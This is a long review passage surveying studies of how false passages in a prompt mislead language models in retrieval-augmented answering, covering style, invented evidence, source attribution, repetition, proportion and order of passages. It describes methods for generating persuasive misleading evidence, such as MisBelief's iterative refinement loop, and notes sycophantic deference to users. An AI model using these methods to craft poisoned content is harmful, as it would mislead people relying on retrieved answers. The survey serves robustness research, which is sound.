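The effect of a document's genre seems to depend on the question. Peng and colleagues tested one-hop questions, which a single fact answers ("Who directed this film?"), and multi-hop questions, which require the model to combine facts ("Where was the director of this film born?"). They selected questions that each model could answer without help, showed it one false passage, and calculated the memorization ratio.

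The versions written as Wikipedia entries and science references misled models more on one-hop questions, while news reports and confident language misled them more on multi-hop questions. When models answered multi-hop questions correctly, they gave the right option a higher probability after reading an encyclopedic, scientific or technical version than after reading a blog, a news report or a version in confident language. The researchers base their contrast between formal, objective text and narrative, subjective text on these results.

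One possible reason is that a reference-style sentence closely resembles the fact needed to answer a one-hop question, while a story supplies links between the steps of a longer question. The experiment does not test this explanation. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the number of steps, because the one-hop questions came from Wikidata, a database of facts, and the multi-hop ones from a separate question collection. The label "narrative, subjective" is imprecise, since a news report need not be subjective and a confidently worded passage need not tell a story.

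The size of the effect is hard to judge because the researchers rescaled the ratios for the six styles to make the differences easier to see. With a single false passage in the prompt, the memorization ratio stayed below 20% for every model they tested. The models mostly gave up their correct answers whatever the type of falsehood, so style could make only a limited difference.

The results for short statements agree only in part. Du and colleagues used facts that need one step, and formal language ranked as persuasive on them, but so did emotional appeals, which are highly subjective. A sentence of emotional pressure from a user is very different from a 500-word blog post, even though both count as subjective in style.

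Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) found in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* that a paragraph's style had little influence on a model's answer compared with its relevance. They used Google to collect web pages on contested questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They then gave a model two paragraphs with opposite answers, in both orders, and required it to answer yes or no. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these comparisons in which the model's answer matched the paragraph's.

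The similarity between the embeddings of the question and the paragraph strongly predicted the win rate for every model except GPT-4. Readability and variety of vocabulary did not predict it. The researchers then had a language model edit the paragraphs that argued for "yes". The control was a paragraph with "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references or other information, or making the tone more objective, left the win rate about the same or lowered it. Edits that increased relevance raised it, even edits as small as an opening line stating that the text was about the question.

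This conflicts with the MisBench results less than it first seems to. Relevance here means closeness to the question. All six versions of a MisBench passage concern the same claim, so they differ little in relevance. Style can matter among equally relevant passages and still matter less than relevance when both vary. The tasks also differed. Wan and colleagues asked questions with no settled answer, told models to use only the supplied text, and always included an opposing paragraph. Peng and colleagues set one false passage against a fact the model knew. The models in the 2024 study, including Llama 2 and the first Claude Instant, are also several generations old.

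### Evidence that looks like proof

False passages also differ in how much support they invent. MisBelief, the framework behind *The Facade of Truth*, uses several model roles to build that support. GPT-4.1 first reads a genuine news article and writes a false claim based on it. Easy claims openly contradict known facts, medium ones mix accurate context with invented details, and hard ones stay close to the article but leave out context or change its logic.

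Next, a Planner drafts several pieces of evidence for the claim. A Reviewer looks for conflicts with well-known facts, and a Refiner rewrites the evidence to remove those conflicts while keeping its misleading point. The two repeat this until the evidence passes or they reach the round limit. The collection has 4,800 claims from eight subject areas, with 200 per difficulty level in each area. Human experts judged 89.5% of the evidence credible.

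The tested model then rated the claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). GPT-5's average ratings were:

| Evidence shown with the claim | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19 | 1.70 | 1.94 |
| Evidence from an earlier method | 1.26 | 1.61 | 1.72 |
| MisBelief, after one round | 2.39 | 3.28 | 3.57 |
| MisBelief, after three rounds | 2.86 | 3.65 | 3.91 |

GPT-5's belief ratings for hard claims rose by 1.97 points, from disbelief to near belief, and 1.63 points of that rise occurred in the first round. The earlier method's evidence slightly lowered its ratings for medium and hard claims, so supporting text does not always increase belief. Ratings also varied by subject, and after three rounds GPT-5 rated hard claims about sport at 4.08 and those about health at 3.21.

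Across the models, belief scores rose by an average of 93.0%, but the percentage depends on where the scale starts. GPT-5's score on hard claims rose from 1.94 to 3.91 on a scale from 1 to 5, an increase of 102%. On a scale from 0 to 4, the same change would be an increase of 210%. The change in points is easier to interpret. GPT-5's rise of 1.97 points is about half the length of the scale.

A belief score is also different from an adoption rate. Wan and colleagues asked models to rate how convincing individual paragraphs were and found little relation between the ratings and the paragraphs' win rates. MisBelief measures belief in the claim rather than the paragraph, so the same weakness may not apply. In 29% of its cases, the models also replaced a cautious recommendation, such as waiting for confirmation, with a riskier one. Still, a rise in belief score from 1.94 to 3.91 can't be used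 to estimate how many answers would change in a RAG system.

MisBelief also doesn't test style alone. The Refiner removes factual conflicts as well as improving the wording, and the evidence adds reports and expert statements that the bare claim lacks. The hard claims distort details of news stories, and a model may not have learned the true details, so giving more credit to a claim supported by several plausible reports is not clearly a mistake. The experiment is better evidence that filters will fail if they rely on a model to judge plausibility, which is why the researchers proposed Deceptive Intent Shielding, a defence based on the apparent purpose of the evidence.

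### When a bare assertion does better

A medical study found that false claims misled models less when they came with invented evidence than when they were simply asserted. The study built on *MedMisBench* (2026), by Zhou, Zou and colleagues, a benchmark of 10,932 medical questions with false statements that support the wrong options. A single false statement lowered average accuracy across 11 model configurations from 71.1% to 38.0%. Every false statement in the original benchmark makes a medical claim, such as a made-up threshold or an exception to a rule, so the benchmark alone doesn't allow a comparison between evidence and bare assertion.

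Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added the missing comparison. For 8,627 of the questions, they wrote a matching sentence that pointed to the same wrong option without any medical content. They appended one of the two sentences to each question and recorded how often the model chose that option:

| Model | With fabricated evidence | With a bare assertion |
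|---|---|---|
| R1-14B, a small open reasoning model | 63% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b, a large open model | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% |

These percentages are shares of all the questions, including those the model got wrong with no added sentence, so they don't measure how often a false sentence changed a correct answer. But accuracy followed the same pattern. R1-14B's accuracy fell from 47% with no added sentence to 20% with the false evidence and 13% with the false assertion. When the added sentence supported the correct option, all three models chose that option more than 88% of the time, which shows that they could use the sentence.

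In this experiment, a "bare assertion" is a sentence that points to an answer option, as an answer key would, rather than one that makes a medical claim. A model can check a medical claim against what it knows, and must work out which option the claim supports. A sentence that points to an option removes both steps. The result may therefore apply more to hints in multiple-choice tests than to plainly worded web pages.

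This result does, however, fit one finding from Wan and colleagues: adding a single sentence that made a paragraph's position obvious raised its win rate, while adding scientific references did not. In both experiments, a clear link to the answer influenced the models more than material a careful human reader would count as support.

These results differ from MisBelief's mainly because the tasks differ. MisBelief asks the model to judge a suspicious claim and supplies several refined pieces of evidence that make the claim look more plausible. Linzmayer and Elhadad ask a medical question and add one sentence, which the model isn't asked to judge. When that sentence was fabricated evidence, it had gone through no rounds of refinement. The two results do not establish whether a long, polished argument for a wrong option would mislead the model more than a pointer to that option.

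The two sentences also seem to affect reasoning at different stages. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 cases in which R1-14B chose the false option without mentioning the added sentence in its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning off at various points, attached the first part to a clean copy of the question and had the model finish the answer 30 times. The wrong answer became 50% likely about 35% of the way through the reasoning with false evidence, and about 72% of the way through with the assertion. They had no matching reasoning from clean questions, so part of the later rise may only reflect when the model usually settles on an answer.

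The false assertion was harder to detect from the final answer than the fabricated evidence was. In a subset of 1,153 questions, the models' visible responses left out the assertion in 73% to 93% of cases, depending on the model, and left out the fabricated evidence in 10% to 54%.

### Who appears to be speaking

The attributed source had a larger effect than most changes of wording in these medical experiments. Zhou and colleagues presented false statements as neutral facts, as a patient's belief, or as coming from an authoritative source such as a guideline or discharge note. Among questions the models had answered correctly, the false statement led to a wrong answer in 69.5% of cases when attributed to an authority, 65.2% when stated neutrally and 18.5% when attributed to a patient. Compared with neutral wording, attributing the statement to a patient reduced wrong answers far more than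 attributing it to an authority increased them.

Attribution also changed how strongly bare assertions affected answers. An assertion raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 chose the false option by 71 points when it was attributed to an authority, 53 when it was neutral and only 4 when it was attributed to a patient. A tester who used only patient statements would conclude that GPT-5.4 almost never accepts an unsupported assertion.

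Clinical models often process discharge notes, which combine a source with a way of writing. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, which announces a study by the hospital's researchers, describes models that treated unsafe advice in such a note as ordinary guidance. Eyal Klang, one of the researchers, concludes that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. MedMisBench's authority and neutral results suggest a more limited conclusion, because an official label made only a small difference once the statement no longer came from a patient.

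Citations add credibility less reliably. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) attached real and fabricated citations to true and false claims and tested seven models. On false claims, citations made the Gemma models and Phi-4 more likely to answer incorrectly, and the Llama, Claude and GPT models less likely to. On true claims, a fabricated citation made every model more likely to deny the fact, by between 3 and 22 percentage points. The prestige of the publication venue made no difference. An invented reference can therefore make a claim less credible to a model, which may partly explain why references did not make the web paragraphs tested by Wan and colleagues more persuasive, while a short "According to the World Factbook" ranked as persuasive in the experiments of Du and colleagues.

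*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* varied the source more systematically. It took multiple-choice questions that four GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models had answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a plausible wrong option. In one experiment, the prompt stated what percentage of previous questions the source had answered correctly. The higher the percentage, the more often models adopted the source's wrong answer. Models were especially influenced by an answer returned by a lookup tool, and most were influenced nearly as much when a user reported that the tool had returned it.

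Much of this behaviour is reasonable, because a source that is usually right deserves more weight, and the model had no way of knowing that the source was wrong in this case. This is a danger for RAG because a false passage can also contain false claims about its source. A page's claim to be right 95% of the time is not evidence that it is, and the reliability of a user's report of a lookup depends on the user.

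A model that resists all sources is not necessarily better at judging them. In a further test, half of the suggestions were correct and addressed questions that the model had initially got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When a trustworthy source made the suggestion, the figures were 27% and 98%, so Opus resisted users more but also missed many useful corrections. The researchers then zeroed 1,000 weights that supported deference to users in each of two open models. This also made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources, which suggests that the two behaviours rely partly on the same mechanisms.

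### When the user and the document disagree

The studies disagree most directly about whether models side with the user or with a retrieved passage when the two conflict. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, found that models sided with the user, while *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* found that they sided with the outside source.

Li and colleagues took questions and passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension collection based on Wikipedia. For each passage, they made a false version by replacing the answer with another entity, then had a language model reword it, so the two versions differed in wording but agreed on nearly everything except the answer. They put one version in the user's message and presented the other as retrieved text, then swapped the two. All six models they tested, including ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama 2, were more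 likely to answer incorrectly when the false passage came from the user. In extreme cases the difference was threefold.

The researchers call this "authority bias", but the authority they mean is the user. In the medical studies, an authority is a guideline or official document, and the user may be a patient whose claims the models heavily discount. Someone who compared these studies only by their labels would think they measured the same thing and got opposite results.

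The experiments also differed in what the user supplied and how the opposing source was described. In the 2025 experiment, the user gave a full passage, as detailed as the retrieved one, and the retrieved text had no label presenting it as reliable. In the 2026 experiment, the user only stated a belief, while the opposing source had a description that made it sound trustworthy. Models in that experiment still followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from a user than from a neutral third party. Models may therefore favour a user over an unlabelled source but favour a source with good credentials over the user, which would fit both results.

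Other differences between the experiments could explain their results. Li and colleagues made one passage true and one false, so a model could use its memory to choose between them. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* gave the user and the source different wrong answers and looked only at cases where the model changed its original answer. In the earlier experiment, the user's passage was also next to the question and ahead of the retrieved text, so its position may have increased its influence. The two experiments also used models that were several years apart. Running both prompts on the same current models, with the order of the passages reversed in half of the trials, would show how much each difference contributes.

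A false source can have the opposite effect depending on when it appears. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an experiment by Ping and colleagues in which fabricated text sources increased deference to a false claim when they accompanied the question, but reduced it when they came after the model had answered. The same paper tested forged document images as a challenge to medical models that read scans, and the forgery increased deference in some models and reduced it in others. In ordinary RAG the passages arrive with the question, so a test that uses them to challenge a finished answer could get the direction of the effect wrong.

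## How the number of false passages changes the answer

Suppose a search returns five passages about the iPhone 16, and three of them name the wrong chip, the A17. The count of false passages is three, and their share is 60%. If two of the three are copies of the third, they are not independent, because all three come from one source. It may also matter whether the false passages come before or after the true ones.

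Experiments on the amount of false evidence often change several things at once. For example, when each new false passage replaces a true one, both the number and the share of false passages rise. To change the number but not the share, a tester can compare one false passage out of two with two out of four. Replacing three copies of a false passage with three separately researched false pages changes only how independent the sources are, provided the pages are as long and persuasive as the copies.

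### What a repeated claim should be worth

We can use odds to calculate how much several false passages should matter. Suppose a model starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the A18 (a probability of 90%), and each false passage divides the odds by 3. The odds fall to 3 to 1 (75%) after one passage, 1 to 1 (50%) after two, and 1 to 3 (25%) after three.

The 3 comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. It means that a passage naming the A17 is three times as likely to turn up if the phone has an A17 as if it has an A18. A second passage should divide the odds by 3 again only if it adds evidence of its own. A website that copied the first passage would have published the same text whichever chip was in the phone, so the copy should leave the odds about the same. A careful reader who recognised three copies would count them once and remain 75% confident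 in the A18, whereas mistaking them for three separate reports would lower that confidence to 25%.

Sources can be more or less independent. Two reviews of a phone provide nearly independent evidence if each reviewer opened it, but little more than one review if both reviewers read the same press release. A model often can't tell which is the case from the text. One of the credible sources in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* was a group of "several independent sources that agree", but a false passage can also describe itself that way. A defence that takes a vote across passages has the same weakness if it counts copies separately.

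The starting odds also affect what the damage looks like. Here is the probability of the true answer when every false passage divides the odds by 3:

| Starting odds | No false passage | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 | 99% | 97% | 92% | 79% |
| 9 to 1 | 90% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 25% | 10% | 4% |

Every false passage has the same weight throughout the table, but its effect on the answer varies. In the top row, the early passages seem almost harmless, while in the bottom row, the first does more damage than the other two combined. A curve that flattens out therefore doesn't prove that a model has started to discount repeated claims.

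### Repeating, rewording and adding detail

Some models give extra weight even to exact copies. *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models* began with a single sentence that contradicted the model's closed-book answer, such as a claim that season 4 of the television series *Chicago Fire* has 15 episodes when the model had said 23. The researchers then made longer versions. Some repeated the sentence word for word, some added paraphrases of it, and some supported the same answer with extra details, such as the title and release date of the first episode. These are the shares of Natural Questions items on which three of the models adopted the contrary answer:

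| Evidence in the prompt | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 48% | 56% | 75% |
| The same sentence three times | 81% | 88% | 73% |
| The sentence and two paraphrases | 87% | 93% | 87% |
| Three sentences with added detail | 59% | 71% | 84% |

The last row comes from a slightly smaller set of questions, on which the single sentence scored 49%, 59% and 76%.

Two exact copies added no information but raised GPT-4's adoption rate by 33 percentage points. Most of that rise came from the first copy, which took the rate to 78%. Copies hardly affected ChatGPT, an older model, but paraphrases did. Claude 3.5 rarely kept its own answer under any condition. Repetition mainly reduced its "Uncertain" replies, which fell from 42% with one sentence to 7% with two paraphrases added.

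GPT-4 and Claude adopted an answer less often when the passages added detail than when they repeated it, although a human reader might find detail more convincing. One possible reason is that the detailed version states the answer fewer times. When the researchers combined the plain sentence with two detailed ones, GPT-4 adopted the answer 70% of the time, more than with detail alone and less than with paraphrases. This result fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the experiment did not control the number of mentions.

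The repeated sentences also appeared together in one short piece of evidence, with no sign that they came from different sources. The models may have treated the repetition as emphasis, a sign that the prompt's writer wanted that answer. A test of whether a model treats copies as agreement between sources has to present them as separate documents.

### Distinct documents against paraphrases

Naphade made that comparison in January 2026 with GroupQA, his collection of controversial yes-or-no questions written by GPT-4o, such as "Does caffeine improve long-term memory?" and "Is nuclear power considered renewable?" For each question, he searched Google for a statement of the "yes" answer and one of the "no" answer. Two language models labelled the side each page took, and he kept the paragraph closest in meaning to the question. Each question has about nine documents on average, split almost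 evenly between the two sides.

Each model first answered with no documents. On a random subset of 200 questions, Naphade then supplied documents that all opposed the model's answer, adding more until the answer flipped or the prompt contained ten. The documents were distinct web paragraphs in one condition and paraphrases of a single paragraph in the other.

| Model | Flipped by distinct documents | Average number needed | Flipped by paraphrases | Average number needed |
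|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 1.27 | 69.8% | 1.67 |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 1.34 | 73.7% | 1.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 1.44 | 75.6% | 2.24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 67.6% | 1.52 | 76.5% | 2.01 |

Paraphrases flipped more answers than distinct evidence did in all four models, but they needed more documents on average. With one or two documents in the prompt, distinct evidence flipped Llama's answer more often, and paraphrases overtook it as the number grew. The averages cover only the questions on which the answer flipped. The average for paraphrases could therefore be higher just because they eventually flipped some answers that distinct documents never did, even if they needed no more documents on the other questions.

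Naphade compares the result to the illusory truth effect, the finding in psychology that people rate repeated statements as more truthful, and concludes that models confuse repetition with consensus. That may be right, but the paraphrases may also have had more chances to flip the answer. A question has fewer than five documents on each side on average, so the distinct documents could have run out first, while a language model can produce as many paraphrases as the test requires. Llama's gap of about seven points on 200 questions could also be due to chance, although that is less likely overall because the four models agree.

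Several distinct documents should usually count for more than one document reworded several times, so even a model that weighed them equally would probably not be reading carefully. But GroupQA does not show how often repetition makes a model believe something false. Its questions are contested, so a document that opposes the model's answer may be correct, and changing the answer may improve it. Models are probably also less sure of these answers than of which chip a phone uses, which would make those answers easier to change.

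Repetition had less effect when the prompt already contained one document on each side. Models then needed more new documents to change their answers. In Llama 3.1 70B, the effect of paraphrases weakened sooner than that of distinct documents, but in some tests of the smaller models, paraphrases still had the stronger effect. With the full, mixed set of documents for each question, the four models changed their original answers only 10% to 22% of the time.

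Asking a model which document influenced its answer is an unreliable way to study these effects. Naphade removed each document in turn to find the one whose absence changed Llama's probabilities the most. When asked to name that document, Llama was right on only 26% of questions.

### The share of the prompt

*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* varied the balance between passages that supported a model's closed-book answer and passages that contradicted it. The models are old, but the design allows comparisons that later studies often lack. The percentages are memorization ratios on PopQA, which leave out "Uncertain" replies:

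| Passages for the model's answer | Passages against it | GPT-4 kept its answer | ChatGPT kept its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 9% | 4% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 1 | 65% | 43% |
| 2 | 2 | 75% | 63% |
| 2 | 1 | 91% | 86% |

Adding one supporting passage to two contrary ones raised GPT-4's ratio from 9% to 50%. Contrary passages therefore lowered the ratio far more when the prompt contained no supporting passage. The odds illustration doesn't account for this because it gives each passage a fixed weight, whatever else the prompt contains.

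On PopQA, both models kept their closed-book answers more often when given two passages on each side instead of one, although the share of passages on each side was still half. The extra passages seem to have helped the side that the model already favoured. On StrategyQA, a collection of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, the change made almost no difference. The supporting passages also included human-written text such as Wikipedia paragraphs, so differences in quality may explain part of the gain on PopQA. Because many of the closed-book answers were wrong, these figures measure how often the models kept their original answers, not how well they resisted false information.

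In *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B prompts of 5, 10 or 20 passages and varied the ratio of truthful to misleading ones from 2:0 through 2:2 to 0:2. The model's answers tended to match whichever side had more passages, a pattern they call "majority rule". Longer prompts did not reliably help. In GroupQA, the models agreed with the majority of the documents on 68% to 73% of questions, so the majority strongly influences the answer but does not always determine it.

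*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) tests what happens as false passages replace true ones. Yigit-Sert took 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions, and kept those that a model answered correctly without documents. Each prompt held three passages, of which none, one, two or three were false. The true passages came from Wikipedia, and Llama 3.1 8B wrote the false ones.

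Of the 74 questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, it got 28 wrong with three clean passages, 31 with one false passage, 34 with two and 42 with three. The number of errors with no false passages was therefore already two thirds of the number with three. Yigit-Sert suggests that the clean passages contained noise or incomplete evidence, since a keyword search had chosen them and nobody had checked that they answered the question. Llama 3.1 8B's error rate rose from 42% with clean passages to 48% with one false passage and 58% with two, then fell to 56% with three.

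GPT-4o's wrong answers also became more definite. Yigit-Sert scored the wording of each answer from 0 for hedged to 2 for definite, and the wrong answers averaged 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with three clean ones. Because the scale stops at 2, the wrong answers must have been mostly hedged after clean passages and nearly all definite after false ones. If a definite wrong answer is worse than a hedged one, the rise from 28 errors to 42 understates the harm.

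### How much one good document can repair

How much a true document helps depends on the other documents the model is given with it. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*. They used two sets of health questions from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems. One set is about COVID-19 treatments and the other is about general health, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. Human assessors had labelled the accompanying web documents as helpful or harmful. The researchers added false documents generated by language models, some by altering existing pages and some from scratch.

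Documents generated from scratch reduced accuracy the most. When the general-health questions were worded to lean towards the truth, GPT-4.1 answered 92.5% correctly with no document, 50.9% with one harmful document by a human author, and 1.7% with one harmful document generated from scratch. Pairing that generated document with a helpful one raised accuracy to 39.1% when the helpful document came first and 45.0% when it came second, recovering less than half of the loss in both cases.

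They also built prompts of ten text segments, with either eight helpful and two false or the reverse. When eight were helpful, GPT-4.1 answered nearly every question correctly. When eight came from false documents generated from scratch, it was right about 4% of the time on general-health questions with the same favourable wording. Two helpful segments out of ten (20%) thus did much less good than one helpful document out of two (50%).

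This is good evidence that the share of false passages matters, but it is not a clean test. The eight segments always came first, each was only part of a document, and with no more than 27 questions, one answer changes the score by about four percentage points. Amirshahi concludes in the later thesis that even one helpful document in an otherwise adversarial pool substantially improves robustness. The results for pairs support this conclusion better than those for pools of ten.

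The researchers also used a reranking model, which reorders candidates by relevance, to select the ten segments. More than 90% of the selected segments came from the generated documents, and GPT-4.1's accuracy on general-health questions with neutral wording was 13%. But generated documents made up about three quarters of the collection, so far more of them were available for selection than in a typical search.

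Newer models may cope better with false evidence when the prompt also contains everything they need. In a diagnostic test for *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, GPT-5.4 answered all 100 tasks correctly when it received the full underlying records, and 91 when the researchers added one false summary. A single search seldom returns such complete evidence.

### Does the order matter?

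The studies agree that the order of passages can change an answer, but they disagree on which position has the advantage. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* gave models one passage supporting their closed-book answer and one contradicting it, in both orders. On PopQA, ChatGPT kept its answer 47% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 40% when it came second. For Llama 2 7B, the effect was reversed and much larger, at 33% and 83%. GPT-4's two figures differed by less than two percentage points. The effect also depended on the questions, since Llama 2's preference for the later passage almost vanished on StrategyQA.

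Later experiments found smaller effects. In GroupQA, Llama 3.1 70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer when the evidence that agreed with it came first. In the health study, helpful documents had a slight advantage when they came second, but the margins of error mostly overlapped. Amirshahi's thesis, however, reports that order affected models' answers in a different task, judging whether scientific and journalistic claims were true.

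A system that puts the best search result at the top could therefore help one model and hurt another. Testers can keep passage order from distorting a comparison by shuffling the passages, or by running each prompt in both orders and averaging the results. Reporting the two orders separately is more informative, because a model that strongly favours the last passage can have the same average as one that ignores position.

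### Steady decline or a damaging first passage

Su and colleagues reported that response quality declined steadily as false evidence accumulated. Fasolino (*In RAG We Trust?*, 2026) found that the first false passage harmed answers the most. He gave a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B three retrieved passages per question and used software to corrupt some of them by swapping a name, changing a number or inserting a "not". The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages.

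| Passages corrupted | Correct answers lost | Answers containing a corrupted value | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The first column of results covers only questions that the model had answered correctly from the clean passages, and the other two cover all its answers. The first corrupted passage lowered accuracy by about 35 points, and each of the next two lowered it by about 18. Adoption of corrupted values peaked at two corrupted passages and then fell, while abstentions kept rising. Adoption and abstention overlap, because in more than half of the answers that contained a corrupted value, the model also declined to commit to an answer.

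These figures count the passages that the software actually changed. Many passages contained no number or name that it could swap, and when Fasolino asked for three changed numbers, the software made all three changes only 6% of the time. In an earlier version of his study, a programming error put one corrupted passage into the condition that was meant to have none. Counting the actual changes corrects both errors, but the questions with three corrupted passages are the ones whose passages were easy to corrupt, and they may differ from the rest. The test also used only 37 distinct questions.

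Fasolino's results and those of Su and colleagues may not conflict. "Steady" could mean only that each extra passage made the answers worse, which is also true of every step in Fasolino's table. The trend also depends on the outcome measured, since the number of correct answers would keep declining while the number of adopted falsehoods would rise and then fall.

If the curves do have different shapes, the other evidence in the prompt is a likely cause. In GroupQA's one-sided test, the first opposing document had no competing evidence. Llama 3.1 70B needed an average of 1.27 documents per flip, so at least 73% of its flips came with the first document, because every other flip needed two or more. Yigit-Sert's test started with three clean passages and replaced them one at a time. GPT-4o made three more errors after the first replacement, three more after the second and eight more after the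 third, which removed the last clean passage. The differences are small, but they run in the opposite direction from Fasolino's.

A smooth average can also hide sudden changes. If a third of a model's answers flip at the first false passage, a third at the second and a third at the third, accuracy falls in a straight line even though each answer changed all at once. Questions on which the model is unsure will tend to flip early and familiar ones late, as in the table of starting odds. The mix of questions can therefore determine whether a study reports a steady decline or a large drop at the first false passage. Harm may not build up at all in longer research tasks, where *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) found that additional false documents did not consistently increase it.

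A tester can separate these explanations by running two series on the same questions. One adds false passages to a fixed set of true ones, and the other replaces the true passages with false ones, one at a time. If accuracy falls much faster in the second series, the decline comes mainly from losing true passages, and retrieving more of them should help. If accuracy falls at a similar rate in both, the false passages cause most of the decline.

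## How closeness to the model's own belief changes the effect of false evidence

Two prompts with the same number of false passages can do very different amounts of harm, because models accept some false claims more readily than others. Su and colleagues found that models were more susceptible to false evidence when it was semantically close to their parametric knowledge. Other studies have found similar effects, but they measured closeness in different ways, and some of their measures partly reflected the model's confidence or whether the passage answered the question.

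### Four ways to measure closeness

Suppose a model's closed-book answer is that the iPhone 16 has an A18 chip, and a passage in the prompt supports a different answer. A tester can take four measurements:

| Measurement | What it compares | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer distance | The false answer and the closed-book answer | Difference or ratio for numbers, graded categories for names |
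| Semantic similarity | The whole passage and the closed-book answer | Cosine between their embeddings |
| Relevance | The passage and the question | Cosine between their embeddings, or a check that both concern the same person, place and date |
| Confidence | The closed-book answer and its alternatives | Probability of the answer's words, or memory strength |

How close a passage's answer is to the model's own can vary separately from how much their wording overlaps, whether they are about the same thing, and how confident the model is. Suppose a model believes that the iPhone 16 has an A18 chip. "The iPhone 16 has a Pentium 4 chip" gives a very different answer in mostly the same words. "The iPhone 16 Pro has an A18 Pro chip" is true and gives a similar answer, but it is about a different phone. The model may be sure or unsure of the A18 whichever passage it reads.

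Semantic similarity is the hardest of these to interpret, because it can be high when two texts contradict each other. The simplest way to turn a sentence into a vector is to count how often each word occurs in it. Calculated this way, these are the cosines between "The bridge opened to traffic in 1932" and three other sentences:

| Sentence | Cosine | Relation to the original |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened to traffic in 1936. | 0.86 | Contradicts it |
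| The bridge hadn't opened to traffic in 1932. | 0.94 | Contradicts it |
| Cars first crossed the bridge in 1932. | 0.57 | Agrees with it |

An embedding model would give the last sentence a higher score, because it learns that cars and traffic are related. The two contradictions would still score high, since they share their subject and nearly all their words with the original.

Even an entailment model can miss a changed value. *Cited but Unused* (2026) replaced the relevant value in every retrieved passage, then tested whether an entailment model could detect claims that the language model had made from memory while citing a passage. The entailment model did no better than chance. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 passages cited for such claims contained the claimed value, yet the entailment model gave claims from memory a higher average score (0.329) than claims that did come from the passages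 (0.214).

A passage with low semantic similarity may also do little harm because it is off the subject. *IRB* (2026) found that when retrieved passages were obviously irrelevant, models discarded them and relied on their own knowledge, which helped them spot questions with a false premise. So if a study finds that similar passages do more harm, the cause could be that their errors are smaller, that they are more relevant, or both. Su and colleagues don't say which in their abstract.

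### Slight and absurd errors in *ClashEval*

*ClashEval*, which tested six models in 2024, measured answer distance in the most detail. GPT-4o wrote the 1,294 questions from web pages about drug doses, news and Olympic records, and from Wikipedia articles containing years, names and places. The researchers then changed the answer in each page. They multiplied doses, news figures and records by ten factors from 0.1 to 10, and moved years by set amounts of up to a century. They gave each name or place a slight, a significant and a comical change. For example, Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

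When the closed-book answer was right and the document was wrong, the models answered as follows:

| Model | Kept its correct answer | Took the false value | Gave another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% |

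The paper's headline figure of more than 60% therefore applies only to the two GPT models. Its separate "context bias" of 15.7% for Claude Opus is apparently calculated with the larger denominator described earlier.

Models followed an altered document less often as the size of the change grew. Models with better overall scores accepted small changes less often, and the rate at which they followed the document also fell faster as the changes grew. At the same size of change, Claude Opus followed wrong documents 30% less often than GPT-4o.

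The researchers also measured confidence, using the average probability that a model gave to the words of its closed-book answer. Models followed the document more often when that probability was low. The slope of this relationship ranged from −0.1 to −0.45, depending on the subject. At −0.45, a model followed the document 4.5 percentage points less often for each ten-point increase in the probability of its own answer. When the researchers ranked the probabilities of answers given with and without the document, and kept whichever answer ranked higher, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. However, this method also made it keep a wrong answer more often when the document was right.

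Some of GPT-4o's answers in the paper don't fit the simple rule that a model more readily accepts values closer to its own answer. Asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It rejected a document that gave 12 mg but accepted one that gave 45 mg, which is further from its own answer. The correct dose was 30 mg, which is closer to 45 than to 12. The researchers measured each change from the correct answer, which matches the model's belief only when the model answers correctly from memory, as GPT-4o did on 47% of the questions.

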